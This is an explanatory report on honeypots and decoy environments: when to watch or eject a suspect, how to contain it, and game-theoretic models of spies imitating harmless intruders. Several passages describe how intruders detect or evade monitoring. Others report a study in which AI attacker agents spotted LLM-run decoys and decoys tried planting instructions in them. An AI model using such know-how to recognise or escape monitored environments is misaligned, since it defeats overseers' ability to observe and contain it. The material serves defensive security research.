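# Honeypots against deceptive agents: when to keep a suspect in a decoy environment and when to eject it

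## What a honeypot reveals, and the choice between watching and ejecting

A honeypot is a computer system, account or file that does no real work and that its owner places where a hostile agent is likely to find it. Honest users have no reason to use it, so anyone who does is suspect, and the owner can watch what they do next. *Demystifying Deception Technology* (Fraunholz, Duque Anton and colleagues, 2018) traces the practice to Clifford Stoll in 1986 and Bill Cheswick in 1991, who both studied intruders by letting them continue under observation.

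The defender is whoever runs the honeypot, watches it and decides what happens next. The suspect is the agent under observation: an outsider who has broken into a network, an employee with a valid password, or a piece of software such as an AI agent. The suspect may be harmless, but if it is hostile, it has good reason to hide that. The defender can eject the suspect (cut off its access) as soon as suspicion arises, or knowingly let it keep acting for a while. That period of watching is called an engagement, and it is hard to know how long one should last.

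### Decoys, from a fake password to a fake network

In *Honeypots*, Spitzner (2003) defined a honeypot as an information resource whose "value lies in unauthorized or illicit use". By that definition, a honeypot need not be a computer. A honeytoken is a planted item, such as a fake password, a bogus credit card number or a file, whose use raises an alarm. A Symantec article (2003) gives what it calls a classic example, in which a hospital adds a record for an invented patient named John F. Kennedy to its database. No doctor is treating him, so an employee who opens the record is most likely prying. Honeytokens take almost no effort to make, and Fraunholz and colleagues list fake user accounts, e-mail addresses, network ports and social network profiles as examples. A defender can put them inside a honeypot or, as *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) points out, on a production system,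 which does real work and which an attacker can harm.

Honeypots that imitate whole machines differ in how much they let the suspect do. A low-interaction honeypot is a program that mimics a few services. Honeyd, an early example, monitors a network's unused addresses and answers anyone who tries to connect to one. If it mimics a file server, it can record the password an intruder tries and the commands that follow, but it answers any command outside its script with an error message. This kind of honeypot is safe because it has no real operating system for the intruder to take over, but it reveals only limited information about the intruder's behavior.

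A high-interaction honeypot is a real machine running real software. It captures whatever the intruder does, including things nobody thought to look for: Spitzner mentions back-door commands that turned up in an obscure network protocol. The price is that an intruder who controls a real machine can use it to attack others. A honeynet joins several honeypots so that they look like a working network, behind a gateway that lets traffic in and restricts what goes out. (That gateway is one form of containment, the barriers that keep a suspect away from production systems and third parties.)

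Most decoys are cheap. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has been running a trial with 121 organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* (2025), the centre wants two million honeytokens and 200,000 low-interaction cloud decoys, compared with a minimum of 5,000 low- and high-interaction decoys on the open internet.

### Why contact with a decoy is strong evidence

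A decoy gets almost no legitimate traffic, so hostile acts are easier to spot there than in ordinary systems, where a security alarm has to pick them out of a mass of legitimate ones. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a storage folder in Amazon's cloud, named to suggest archived company finances and filled with invented files such as a list of access keys. The folder sits in the same account as the company's real data, where anyone with working credentials can reach it, but no legitimate task leads there.

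Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after an observation, shows how much such a contact is worth. It is simplest in odds:

*odds of hostility after the observation = odds of hostility before it × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the suspect is hostile than if it is harmless.

Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 on some network is hostile, so that the odds start at 1 to 999. An ordinary alarm goes off in 90% of hostile sessions and in 1% of innocent ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.01, or 90. The odds rise to 90 to 999, which is a probability of about 8%. Now suppose that 50% of hostile sessions touch a decoy and only 0.01% of innocent ones do. The ratio is 5,000, the odds become 5,000 to 999, and the probability is about 83%. In a million sessions the counts look like this:

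| | Ordinary alarm | Contact with a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile sessions that trigger it (of 1,000) | 900 | 500 |
| Innocent sessions that trigger it (of 999,000) | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 5,000 |
| Probability that a triggering session is hostile | about 8% | about 83% |

The decoy misses half of the intruders, but contact with it is much stronger evidence of hostility than an ordinary alarm because only 0.01% of innocent sessions touch it. If careless placement raises that rate to 1%, the likelihood ratio drops to 50 and the probability that a session touching the decoy is hostile falls to just under 5%, which is worse than for the ordinary alarm. Avoiding the decoy is only weak evidence of innocence, since a session that never touches it is still about half as likely to be hostile as it was at the start.

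The disappointing 8% is an instance of the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the thing it tests for is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considers a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Only 1 record in 50,000 is then hostile. If a detector missed nothing and flagged just 1 innocent record in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged 1 innocent record in 1,000, about 2% would be. There were no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so Axelsson turned to research on operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm once half of its warnings are false.

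Interacting with a decoy does not prove malicious intent. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, overstate the case when they write that an interaction with a honeynet "directly reveals malicious activities". A person can mistype an address and land on a honeypot by accident, as *Stochastic Tools for Network Intrusion Detection* (2017) notes, and the Symantec article allows for a confused employee looking in the wrong place. Ben Salem (2012), in *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, planted decoy documents among users' own files and had volunteers act as someone using a stolen account. With well-placed decoys, the monitoring software detected every impostor within ten minutes, but legitimate users also opened some of the decoys by accident.

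### What the defender buys by watching

A first contact usually leaves some doubt about whether the suspect is hostile, and one reason to keep it in the decoy is to reduce that doubt. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that when a threat is rare, acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting for a time before responding.

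Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Suspicion Adds Up*, put a price on the waiting. Their model has five employees, one of them malicious, and an employer who acts against anyone who has touched decoys a set number of times. For each threshold (one, two or three contacts) they chose the number of decoys and the length of monitoring that gave the lowest expected cost. The answer depends on which mistake hurts more:

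- When a false accusation cost ten times as much as one unit of time with the malicious employee undetected, waiting for a second contact cut the median cost by 74%, and waiting for a third cut it by 81–88%.
- When the two cost the same, the savings were 42% and 55–60%.
- When the undetected attack was ten times as expensive, waiting raised the median cost by 9–14%, and acting at the first contact was usually cheapest.

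The contact rates in these scenarios are illustrative, and they describe fairly weak decoys. A malicious employee touches a given decoy at most 20 times as often as an innocent one, and in the least favourable scenario less than twice as often. If one employee in five is malicious, a first contact therefore raises the probability of malice to at most 83%, and in the worst scenario to no more than about 30%. This is why a second contact is valuable in these scenarios. If the decoys had the worked example's ratio of 5,000, the first contact would have made malice almost certain.

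Even when a suspect is clearly hostile, watching it also lets the defender learn what it wants and how it works. Firewalls and similar tools detect addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of files, which, as Huang and Zhu point out, an attacker can easily change. An attacker's tools and methods are harder to replace. A defender who ejects an intruder in the first minute may have only an address to block, and the intruder can come back from another one. The bait an intruder chooses shows what it is after. Stoll planted files to find out what his intruder wanted, and included a postal address for requesting more documents so that the intruder might reveal who he was by writing to it.

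Two models of attacker engagement treat later hours of watching as worth less than earlier ones. In *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats*, Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) assume that there is a fixed amount to learn about each attacker and track how much remains, which may be called the residual information. A defender who has recorded the time of entry and the type of malware may still be waiting for the intruder to seek wider access, which could reveal its objective. After that attempt, there may be little left to learn. Huang and Zhu doubt that anyone can know the total in advance, or that a total even exists, and instead assume that the value of information falls steadily over time.

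Finally, a decoy can delay a suspect's attacks on real systems. Some low-interaction honeypots do little more than stall automated scanners by holding their connections open. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the National Cyber Security Centre counts the hours attackers lose to false systems and fake credentials among the main attractions of decoys. The delay is a real benefit when the suspect is one person working in a single session. It is easy to overrate for software that can run many sessions at once, because the software may attack a production system while it explores the decoy.

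Watching a suspect also brings a security risk and a running cost. The security risk is the harm the defender can expect from the suspect while keeping it. The suspect may break through the containment or use a honeypot to attack someone else, and if it moves freely around the network, it will spend part of its time on production systems. The running cost covers the staff who watch, the upkeep of the decoy and the false traffic that makes it look alive. A suspect that recognises the decoy can also undo the benefits of watching, either by leaving or by behaving misleadingly, so that the defender spends money to gather false information. Even without a clever opponent, badly configured decoys can miss threats, give false reassurance and let attackers in, as the British trial found.

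### When to stop

A defender observing a suspect must repeatedly decide whether to eject it now or keep watching. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. The rule is to keep the suspect for as long as the surveillance gain, the expected value of what further watching will reveal, exceeds the expected harm plus the running cost.

In an invented example, the next hour of watching should yield information worth $500. Staff cost $100 an hour, and there is a 1% chance that the suspect breaks out and does $20,000 of damage, an expected harm of $200. The hour is therefore worth a net $200, and the defender keeps the suspect in the decoy. By evening the defender has seen most of the suspect's tricks, and another hour should yield only $250 of information. That is less than the $300 in staff costs and expected harm, so the defender should eject the suspect.

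The comparison between watching and ejecting has to cover the whole expected future, including the defender's option to eject later. In the model of Pawlick and colleagues, the defender sometimes does better to leave an intruder on a production system, even though it does damage there and the defender learns nothing, because it may move into a honeypot next and there may still be a lot to learn. A defender who considered only the next hour would always eject it immediately. Ejection also does harm if the suspect turns out to be innocent, because it amounts to a false accusation, which counts heavily in the calculations of Mehrani and colleagues.

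Applying the rule numerically requires two tools. The first is the Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, the defender observes the current state (say, "intruder in a honeypot, half of the information still to be collected") and picks an action. The state and action determine the immediate reward and the probability of each possible next state. Solving the model gives a policy, which specifies the best action in every state.

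In a Markov decision process, the defender's action can change what the suspect is likely to do next, but the probabilities for each action in each state are fixed, so the suspect does not work out the defender's policy and adapt to it. A suspect that reasons about the defender calls for a game, a model in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, describe two forms common in work on decoys. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits itself first and the other responds, which suits a defender whose habits an attacker can study. In a signalling game, one side knows something about itself, such as whether it is hostile, and the other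 has to infer it from what the first side does.

Their survey also summarises a game by Horák and colleagues (2017) in which an intruder moves inwards through the layers of a network, unsure whether the defender has detected it. In equilibrium, the defender keeps the intruder in the network while the intruder is confident that it is undetected, and ejects it otherwise.

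## Building a decoy that is believable and contained

In the game of Horák and colleagues, the defender keeps an intruder only while the intruder believes it is undetected. The defender therefore needs a decoy that looks real to the intruder but keeps it from hurting anyone. These two requirements conflict throughout the design, because a suspect can notice almost any barrier. The builder has to choose what the decoy imitates, how much the suspect may do in it, what to record and what to let out of it.

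### What the decoy imitates and how much it permits

What a decoy imitates largely determines which intruders it attracts. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* paper on the basics of honeynets (2005) reports that most of the group's own honeynets were default installations of common operating systems. Because nobody had a reason to value them, they attracted worms, automated scans and unskilled intruders, and very few captured an advanced attacker. A bare installation with no activity is also easy to recognize as a decoy. Huang and Zhu describe a honeynet that copies the structure of the production network, with separate honeypots for components such as the database and the sensors. An intruder that wants data will spend its time at the false database, so the defender can learn its goal, provided the intruder behaves there as it would on the real one.

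Some well-chosen obstruction in a decoy can make an attacker bring out tools it would not otherwise use. Wagener, State and colleagues point out in *Self Adaptive High Interaction Honeypots Driven by Game Theory* that a very restrictive honeypot reveals little because the attacker can do little in it, while a very tolerant one lets the attacker quickly get what it came for using only some of its tools. This complicates the view, roughly that of the Honeynet Project, that the defender learns more when a decoy permits more.

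### What to record

The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* paper on second-generation honeynets (2005) recommends recording at three layers: the firewall's log of connections, a full copy of every packet that enters or leaves, and activity on the honeypot itself. Activity on the honeypot is the hardest to capture because intruders encrypt their connections, so their keystrokes can't be read from the copied packets. The project used Sebek, a hidden addition to the honeypot's kernel (the core of its operating system), to read the keystrokes after the machine had decrypted them and send them to a separate collector. Records must not stay on the honeypot, where the intruder could find, alter or delete them.

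Some intruders look for such monitoring. Some attackers on the honeypot that Wagener and colleagues ran in early 2009 installed their own command shell, apparently to avoid a monitored one. Others replaced the remote-login server or modified the kernel.

The defender also needs an alarm, since a perfect record is of little use if nobody knows an engagement has begun. Outbound connections are the obvious trigger, but the Honeynet Project warns against relying on them alone because an intruder may never make one.

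### The honeywall, and what may leave

All traffic in and out of a honeynet passes through one gateway, the honeywall. In the Honeynet Project's design, the honeywall is a bridge, which joins two parts of the same network without having an address on either. Packets that cross it therefore show no sign of an extra stop. The defender controls the honeywall over a third, separate connection.

If the honeywall blocked all outbound traffic, most intruders would soon notice, because they break into machines to download tools, join chat channels, send mail or attack someone else. Some deliberately test for blocking. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes how spammers in 2004 checked proxy servers, which relay other people's traffic. The spammers used a program that told the proxy to connect back to their own machine. If the proxy reported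 success but no connection arrived, it was a honeypot.

If the honeywall blocked too little, the defender would be giving attackers a machine to use. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) complained in *Practical Containment for Measuring Modern Malware Systems* that researchers who run live malware often treat containment superficially or ignore it.

Under the Honeynet Project's compromise, the honeywall counts outbound connections and blocks any beyond a limit. The default limit is 15 a day for TCP, the protocol that carries web pages, mail and remote logins. That is enough to fetch some tools but far too few for mass scanning or flooding a victim with traffic. A worm could still infect other machines with its first 15 connections, so the honeywall also compares each outgoing packet with a list of known attacks. It can drop a matching packet or alter it so that the attack arrives but does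 nothing. Alteration is harder to detect, because the intruder sees the attack reach its target and cannot work out why it fails.

To illustrate what each part contributes, suppose that every outbound attack has a 2% chance of success. With 15 attempts a day, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. If the packet filter stops nine attacks in ten, the chance per attempt falls to 0.2% and the daily chance to about 3%. The filter doesn't stop a new attack that is not on its list, so the daily chance returns to 26%, and the defender would have to lower the limit or end the engagement sooner.

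The connection limit can expose the decoy if an intruder notices that the sixteenth connection always fails, especially when the defender has kept the published default. The project therefore urges defenders to customise their settings. It also wants the barriers to fail closed, so that all outbound traffic stops if a filter crashes or a disk fills up. And it wants a trained person watching whenever an intruder seems to have got in, because automatic filters handle new methods badly and a person can shut the whole honeynet down.

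### Three risks and their traces in the logs

Huang and Zhu list three ways an engagement can go wrong: the suspect recognises the honeynet, the suspect gets past the honeywall into production systems, or the information gained does not justify the engagement.

If a suspect recognises the decoy and leaves, the operator can see the session stop, perhaps just after a failed download or a run of test connections to a single outside address. It is much harder to tell when a suspect stays and misleads the operator, because deliberately misleading behaviour can leave the same records as genuine behaviour.

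Attempts to break out appear in the firewall log, which gave the Honeynet Project its first warning of outbound attacks. The signs are connections towards production addresses, or a burst of connections that ends in a series of "drop" entries. A suspect that gets around the honeywall may leave no trace in that log, so the defender also has to monitor the production systems, where the evidence will be.

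The defender has to judge when an engagement is no longer worth its cost, because no log entry shows it. This means comparing the hours and money spent with what is new in the records, such as a tool, a target, or an address from which the intruder downloads software. If the last several hours contain only repeats, the engagement probably costs more than it is worth.

Stricter outbound control makes a breakout less likely but also lowers the value of what the defender can observe. In Huang and Zhu's mathematical model, the degree of control is one of the defender's choices. The defender in this model avoids changing its approach while the suspect remains on the same honeypot, because the suspect might notice the change.

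### Honeypots that decide command by command

In 1991, Bill Cheswick faked system failures by hand to draw out his intruder. Wagener and colleagues automated this with a honeypot that either runs each program the attacker tries to start or returns an error. A blocked attacker can retry, look for another way to the same goal, or quit.

They treated this as a game and used the records of their 2009 honeypot, which had 637 successful logins, to estimate how likely attackers were to go from one program to the next. In the version of the game that they preferred, the payoffs are:

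*attacker's payoff = probability of the route taken ÷ probability of the likeliest route to the same goal*

*honeypot's payoff = 1 − attacker's payoff*

If the most likely route has a probability of 0.30 and blocking forces the attacker onto a detour with a probability of 0.06, the attacker's payoff is 0.2 and the honeypot's is 0.8. In the computed equilibrium, the honeypot randomly blocks either 10% of programs (in 54% of cases) or 90% (in 46%). A blocked attacker quits with a probability of 30% or 40%.

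Wagener (2011), in *Self-Adaptive Honeypots Coercing and Assessing Attacker Behaviour*, tried this on real intruders for nine days in January 2010. The 31 attackers ran on average 3.45 more commands than those on the ordinary honeypot, an increase of 55%. This result is a weak basis for a policy because the trial was short and the comparison data came from a year earlier.

A second system, Heliza, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn the most reward. Heliza could allow a command, block it, falsify the result or print an insult. The insult was partly a test of whether the attacker was human, since a script would not reply. Wagener ran Heliza until it had recorded 349 successful attacks, then compared these with the same number on an ordinary high-interaction honeypot and on Hali, a fake shell that falsified every reply.

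Heliza learned to allow *wget*, a common download command, when Wagener rewarded it for collecting attackers' tools, but it learned to falsify the command's result when he rewarded it for taking up attackers' time. A defender therefore has to decide what the engagement is for before deciding what to permit.

With the first reward, attackers tried to use their own programs about three times as often on Heliza as on the ordinary honeypot. This overstates Heliza's advantage, because the count includes attempts that Heliza obstructed. It allowed only 21% of the attempts, and Wagener attributes part of the increase to the blocking. Still, attackers on Hali installed no tools of their own, so falsifying everything was clearly worse. Heliza did no better than the ordinary honeypot for roughly the first 25 attackers, so a defender with a single important suspect would want a system that had already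 learned from other attackers.

Only 15% of the 86 attackers who received an insult left immediately. Some of the rest seem to have thought that another intruder was insulting them. Several replied in Romanian from German, French and Spanish addresses, so Wagener inferred that they were using hijacked machines in those countries as relays.

An intruder can get around this kind of control by installing a script and scheduling it to run later, which Heliza would treat as the system's own activity and allow. A later honeypot, Asgard, learns to protect itself as well as to collect tools. In *A Comparison of an Adaptive Self-Guarded Honeypot*, it gathered better attacker data than Cowrie, a widely used honeypot that imitates a remote-login service, while blocking or falsifying commands that might deeply compromise it.

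### Decoys that run on language models

Wagener's adaptive honeypots give the intruder a complete operating system. A language model can instead generate the replies a machine would give, which leaves the intruder no machine to take over. This approach could give varied answers at little risk, but the early results that Bridges and colleagues collected were mixed. In one experiment, by Weber and colleagues, five computer science students judged more than 1,400 replies to shell commands and found only 52% convincing. The model also cannot carry out the commands, so its output may show that a file has finished downloading when no request has reached the attacker's server.

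The most systematic test so far is *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026). It used 16 small web applications, including a forum, a shopping cart and a login service, each with a specific goal for the attacker, such as deleting a database table or changing the administrator's password. Five inexpensive language models simulated the applications. The attackers were four AI agents built on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were told to give up if the goal was out of reach, and they were allowed to report a honeypot and leave.

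In control tasks, the agents also attacked real versions of the applications, some vulnerable and some secure, to test whether they could hack and how often they mistook a real system for a decoy. Claude Code, the strongest agent, succeeded against 98.8% of the vulnerable applications. The decoys also had to pass the ordinary function tests for the applications they imitated.

Decoys written by language models held agents for an average of 78.5 requests per visit, about 2.6 times the 30.7 for decoys that answered by fixed rules. The agents identified the rule-based decoys most of the time and the model-written ones in 24% of visits. They often recognized the model-written decoys by contradictory answers or slow replies. The median reply took between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds, depending on the model. A faster model cut this to 0.6 seconds and reusing stored replies cut it to 0.2, but the stored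 replies raised the detection rate from 50% to 79%.

The attacking agents' model fees were on average 3.5 times those of the decoys. The defender loses this advantage when the attacker is cheap to run. With Claude Haiku 4.5 playing the application and a simple agent on Gemini 3 Flash attacking it, the decoy cost more than three times as much to run as the attack. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the defender's staff.

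Vero and colleagues then gave the decoys additional instructions:

| Instruction to the decoy | Requests per visit | Visits in which the agent reported a honeypot | Function tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the application | 78.5 | 24% | 84% |
| Also convince the attacker that the application cannot be hacked | 101.9 | 45% | 84% |
| Also try to plant instructions in an attacking AI agent | 49.1 | 50% | 62% |

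The decoy's attempts to plant instructions often failed and only exposed it as a decoy. It sometimes made these attempts even in reply to harmless test requests. Persuasion led to longer visits, but nearly twice as many ended in detection. Whether persuasion is worth using depends on whether the defender wants to keep the attacker busy or keep deceiving it.

### What the length of a visit means

Most of these experiments measure success by the length of the visit, which is ambiguous. Bridges and colleagues warn that a short visit may mean the attacker has detected the honeypot, or only that the attack was simple. In an internet trial by Guan and colleagues, the best language-model honeypot raised the average session from 2.96 commands to 5.83, excluding scans, but simple scanning scripts made up 99.2% of all activity.

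Average visit length can be badly misleading. Suppose a decoy has 1,000 visitors, and 992 are scripts that leave after a command or two whatever they find. Of the other eight, six recognise the decoy and leave just as quickly. Only six of the 998 short visits, or 0.6%, are then detections, so the average would barely reflect the decoy's failure with six of the eight visitors who mattered.

A long visit doesn't always mean that the decoy is convincing. One of Wagener's attackers retried a command 116 times, probably to find out how the honeypot made its decisions. One variant in *Honeyval* saved computation by omitting the session history when it seemed irrelevant to the current request. Against Gemini CLI, the share of function tests passed fell from 97% to 61% and detection rose from 38% to 66%, yet the average visit grew from 82.6 requests to 110.1. The decoy's inconsistencies may have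 given the agent more to investigate. A defender should therefore interpret a visit's length alongside what the suspect revealed and what happened just before it left.

### Checks before admitting a suspect

Testing starts with the outer barrier, the honeywall, because the Honeynet Project puts containment ahead of recording. Its procedure needs a test machine outside the honeywall. The defender connects from that machine to a honeypot, then uses the honeypot's own console to open connections back to it. If the limit is fifteen, the sixteenth connection should fail. To test the packet filter, the defender switches on a harmless practice rule, such as one that blocks the old remote-login protocol Telnet, and checks that an outbound Telnet connection times out. If the filter alters packets, the defender has to inspect them on the outer side of the honeywall, because they are still unaltered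 on the inner side. The defender must remove the practice rules afterwards, or an intruder could run the same test. It also makes sense to stop the filter on purpose and confirm that nothing gets out.

These trials should leave traces in all three layers of the record and set off the alarm. If any trace is missing, the defender would miss the same act by a real suspect. O'Reilly's *Requirements*, a checklist for honeynets, calls for at least two layers of control, two methods of alerting, and a way to intervene by hand. The Honeynet Project adds that the defender should restart the gateway and repeat everything.

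Someone other than the builder should test whether a decoy is realistic, because the builder knows which weak spots to avoid. Bridges and colleagues describe a study by Johnson and colleagues in which four security professionals attacked both a real server and a language-model imitation, then rated how realistic each seemed. They were not told that either might be a honeypot. Including a real server matters because some testers also mistake real systems for decoys. In *Honeyval*, Gemini CLI reported about a quarter of the genuine applications as honeypots.

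## Judging from behaviour whether the suspect is hostile

If the defender still doubts whether a suspect is hostile after its first contact with the decoy, the defender has to judge from what the suspect does next. Each later action may be weak evidence, so the defender needs a way to combine the evidence and a rule for when there is enough to decide.

### Two thresholds

After each act, the defender applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of hostility by the likelihood ratio of that act. The rule for stopping is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The defender fixes two thresholds in advance and keeps a running product of the likelihood ratios. The defender judges the suspect hostile if the product reaches the upper threshold, clears the suspect if it falls to the lower one, and otherwise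 watches one more act.

Suppose that a hostile suspect opens a restricted file in 4 of every 7 acts and a harmless one in 1 of every 7. Opening such a file then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and any other act has a ratio of 3/7 divided by 6/7, or 0.5. The thresholds depend on how many mistakes the defender will accept. If α is the share of harmless suspects that the defender condemns and β the share of hostile ones that it clears, then, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the following holds to a close approximation:

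*upper threshold = (1 − β) ÷ α*

*lower threshold = β ÷ (1 − α)*

With α at 1% and β at 5%, the thresholds are 95 and about 0.05. Four restricted files in a row bring the product to 256, and the suspect is judged hostile. Five other acts in a row bring it down to 0.03, and the suspect is judged harmless. While the product stays between the thresholds, the suspect remains under observation. The test takes about ten acts on average for a hostile suspect and about nine for a harmless one.

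Wald's sequential probability ratio test saves time over watching a fixed number of acts and judging at the end, because it can stop early when suspects give themselves away. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics puts the average saving at 50% or more in many cases. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied the test on real networks to outsiders who try random addresses in search of weak servers, and found that four or five connection attempts were enough in practice to detect such a scanner.

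The test is proven optimal only for suspects who behave in one of the two ways the defender has assumed. If the true rate of suspicious acts lies between the two assumed rates, the product can take a long time to reach either threshold, and the test may need more observations than one with a fixed period. Multiplying also assumes that the acts are independent. A script that opens forty files in a second reflects one decision, so a defender who multiplies by 4 for each file will be far too sure of the result.

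A hostile suspect makes both problems worse, because it can choose how to behave.

### The spy and the spammer

Bao, Kreidl and Musacchio (2012), in *A Network Security Classification Game*, studied a suspect of this kind. Their defender runs a file server, which holds the secrets, and a mail server. The intruder is either a spammer or a spy, and attacks one of the two servers in every period. The spammer wants the mail server, but in the main scenarios it attacks the file server 10% of the time while looking around. It never adapts to the defender. The spy wants the file server and chooses how often to attack it. Whenever it attacks the mail server instead, it gives up a chance at the file server in order to look like a spammer.

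(The spammer is hardly innocent. It stands for the suspect who does not deserve the drastic response, and the same reasoning would apply to an honest employee who strays into the wrong folder now and then.)

The defender pays for harm done during the watching as well as for mistakes:

- Each file-server hit by a spy costs 1, and the spy gains the same amount.
- Each mail-server hit by a spammer costs 0.01.
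- Condemning a spammer as a spy costs 10 in the first two scenarios.
- A spy that the defender clears goes on attacking forever. Future harm counts for 1% less with each period, so an endless series of attacks at a rate of 0.244 per period costs 24.4 in total.

The spy in this model chooses only its rate of file-server attacks, then attacks at random in each period with that probability. Bao and colleagues justify this randomness well by proving that, for a given average number of file-server hits, independent random hits are the hardest to tell from the spammer's. Their assumption that the spy keeps the same rate after the defender has cleared it is harder to accept, since a real spy could lie low until cleared and then take everything. They reply that a real defender would notice the sudden change and reopen the case, but they leave that longer game out of the model.

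### Watching for a fixed period

In the first version of the game, the defender chooses in advance how many periods to watch, counts the file-server hits and classifies the intruder as a spy if the count reaches a threshold. Bao and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, meaning an attack rate that is the spy's best choice when the defender has prepared for exactly that rate.

When 1 intruder in 100 is a spy, the spy can always do better by attacking the file server at a different rate from the one the defender expects. If the defender expects a stealthy spy, which attacks the server only slightly more often than a spammer does, telling them apart would take too long to be worthwhile. The defender therefore clears everybody, and the spy does best by attacking the server in every period. Testing becomes worthwhile when the expected rate reaches about 0.375. The defender then watches for 17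 periods, and the spy's best rate drops abruptly from 1 to about 0.27. At higher expected rates the defender watches for less time, and the spy's best rate rises but stays below the expected one.

In the second scenario, 1 intruder in 10 is a spy, and the defender starts testing at a lower expected rate and watches for longer. At first the spy attacks at the full rate without imitating anyone, because such long access is worth certain detection at the end. It continues until the defender expects a rate of about 0.431 and has shortened the observation period enough to make hiding worthwhile. A long observation period on real servers can therefore encourage theft.

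Bao and colleagues found an exception when the penalty for a false accusation is only 0.08 and 1 intruder in 1,000 is a spy. The defender then judges on a single act, so a spy who attacks at rate *r* escapes with probability 1 − *r* and goes on to collect *r* per period. The product *r*(1 − *r*) is largest when *r* is one half, which is close to the equilibrium rate.

These results concern equilibria in which each side settles on one course of action. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) keeps the fixed period but lets both sides randomise, and an equilibrium then always exists. The spy chooses how many times to hit the file server and wants to stay just below the defender's threshold. The defender wants to set the threshold at exactly the spy's number of hits, so either side loses if the other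 can predict its choice.

In one of their examples, the period has seven slots, and the spy gains 1 from each file-server hit and loses 15 if detected. The defender sets the threshold at each number of hits from two to seven with probability 1/15, and in the remaining 60% of cases clears the intruder whatever it does. Within that range, one more hit gains the spy 1 but raises its chance of detection by 1/15, an expected loss of 1, so the spy gains nothing on average by making more or fewer hits.

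In this equilibrium, the spy spreads its counts from two to seven hits in the same proportions as the spammer, so a count of five is no better evidence of a spy than a count of two. The defender still benefits, because the spy has to hold back to keep up the imitation.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) extended this to suspects whom the defender judges on many features at once. The defender still has to randomise in most cases, but it loses nothing by ranking behaviour solely by how much an attacker would gain from it. This differs from looking for unusual behaviour, because a common act that would greatly benefit an attacker deserves much more suspicion than an odd one that would be useless to them. The model assumes that both sides know the normal pattern of behaviour and each other's payoffs, which is more than either is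 likely to know in practice.

### Deciding after every act

In the second version of the game by Bao and colleagues, the defender may clear the intruder, judge it a spy or keep watching after each of its acts. For any given rate of attack, the defender's best reply is a form of Wald's test whose thresholds are probabilities that the intruder is a spy. An equilibrium now often exists. The spy has no fixed period to exploit, and a run of file-server hits brings the judgement forward, so its best rate of attack changes gradually with the defender's expectations.

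In the first scenario, where 1 intruder in 100 is a spy, the spy attacks the file server in about 24.4% of periods in equilibrium. The defender clears the intruder when the probability that it is a spy falls to about 0.7% and condemns it when the probability reaches about 77.3%.

A file-server hit has a likelihood ratio of 0.244/0.1, or 2.44, and a mail-server hit has a ratio of 0.756/0.9, or 0.84. If the probability that the intruder is hostile starts at 1%, consecutive file-server hits raise it to 2.4%, 5.7%, 13%, 26%, 47%, 68% and 84%, and the seventh is enough to judge the intruder hostile. Two mail-server hits at the start lower the probability to 0.708%, and a third lowers it to 0.595%. The intruder is cleared after either the second or the third, depending on how Bao and colleagues rounded the threshold.

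The two thresholds are so far from symmetrical because of the losses involved. A defender who had to decide at the outset would do much better to clear the intruder, with an expected loss of 0.24 (a 1% chance of losing 24.4), than to condemn it, with an expected loss of 9.9 (a 99% chance of losing 10). The defender watches at all only because observing the next act adds an expected loss of about 0.011, which is small compared with the loss from letting a spy go.

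The second scenario, with ten times as many spies, has a different balance. In this table the first three rows are values that Bao and colleagues report, and the others are arithmetic from those values:

| | 1 intruder in 100 is a spy | 1 intruder in 10 is a spy |
|---|---|---|
| Spy's rate of file-server attacks | 0.244 | 0.146 |
| Clear at a probability of | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Condemn at a probability of | 0.773 | 0.698 |
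| Likelihood ratio of a file-server hit | 2.44 | 1.46 |
| Likelihood ratio of a mail-server hit | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| File-server hits in a row that condemn | 7 | 8 or 9 |
| Mail-server hits at the start that clear | 2 or 3 | 23 or 24 |
| Spies cleared by such a start | 43–57% | 2–3% |

The defender is far more patient, and the spy far more careful, when spies are common. If spies are rare, the defender lets a great many of them go almost immediately. About 43% of spies (0.756³) would produce three mail-server hits in a row by chance, as would 73% of spammers.

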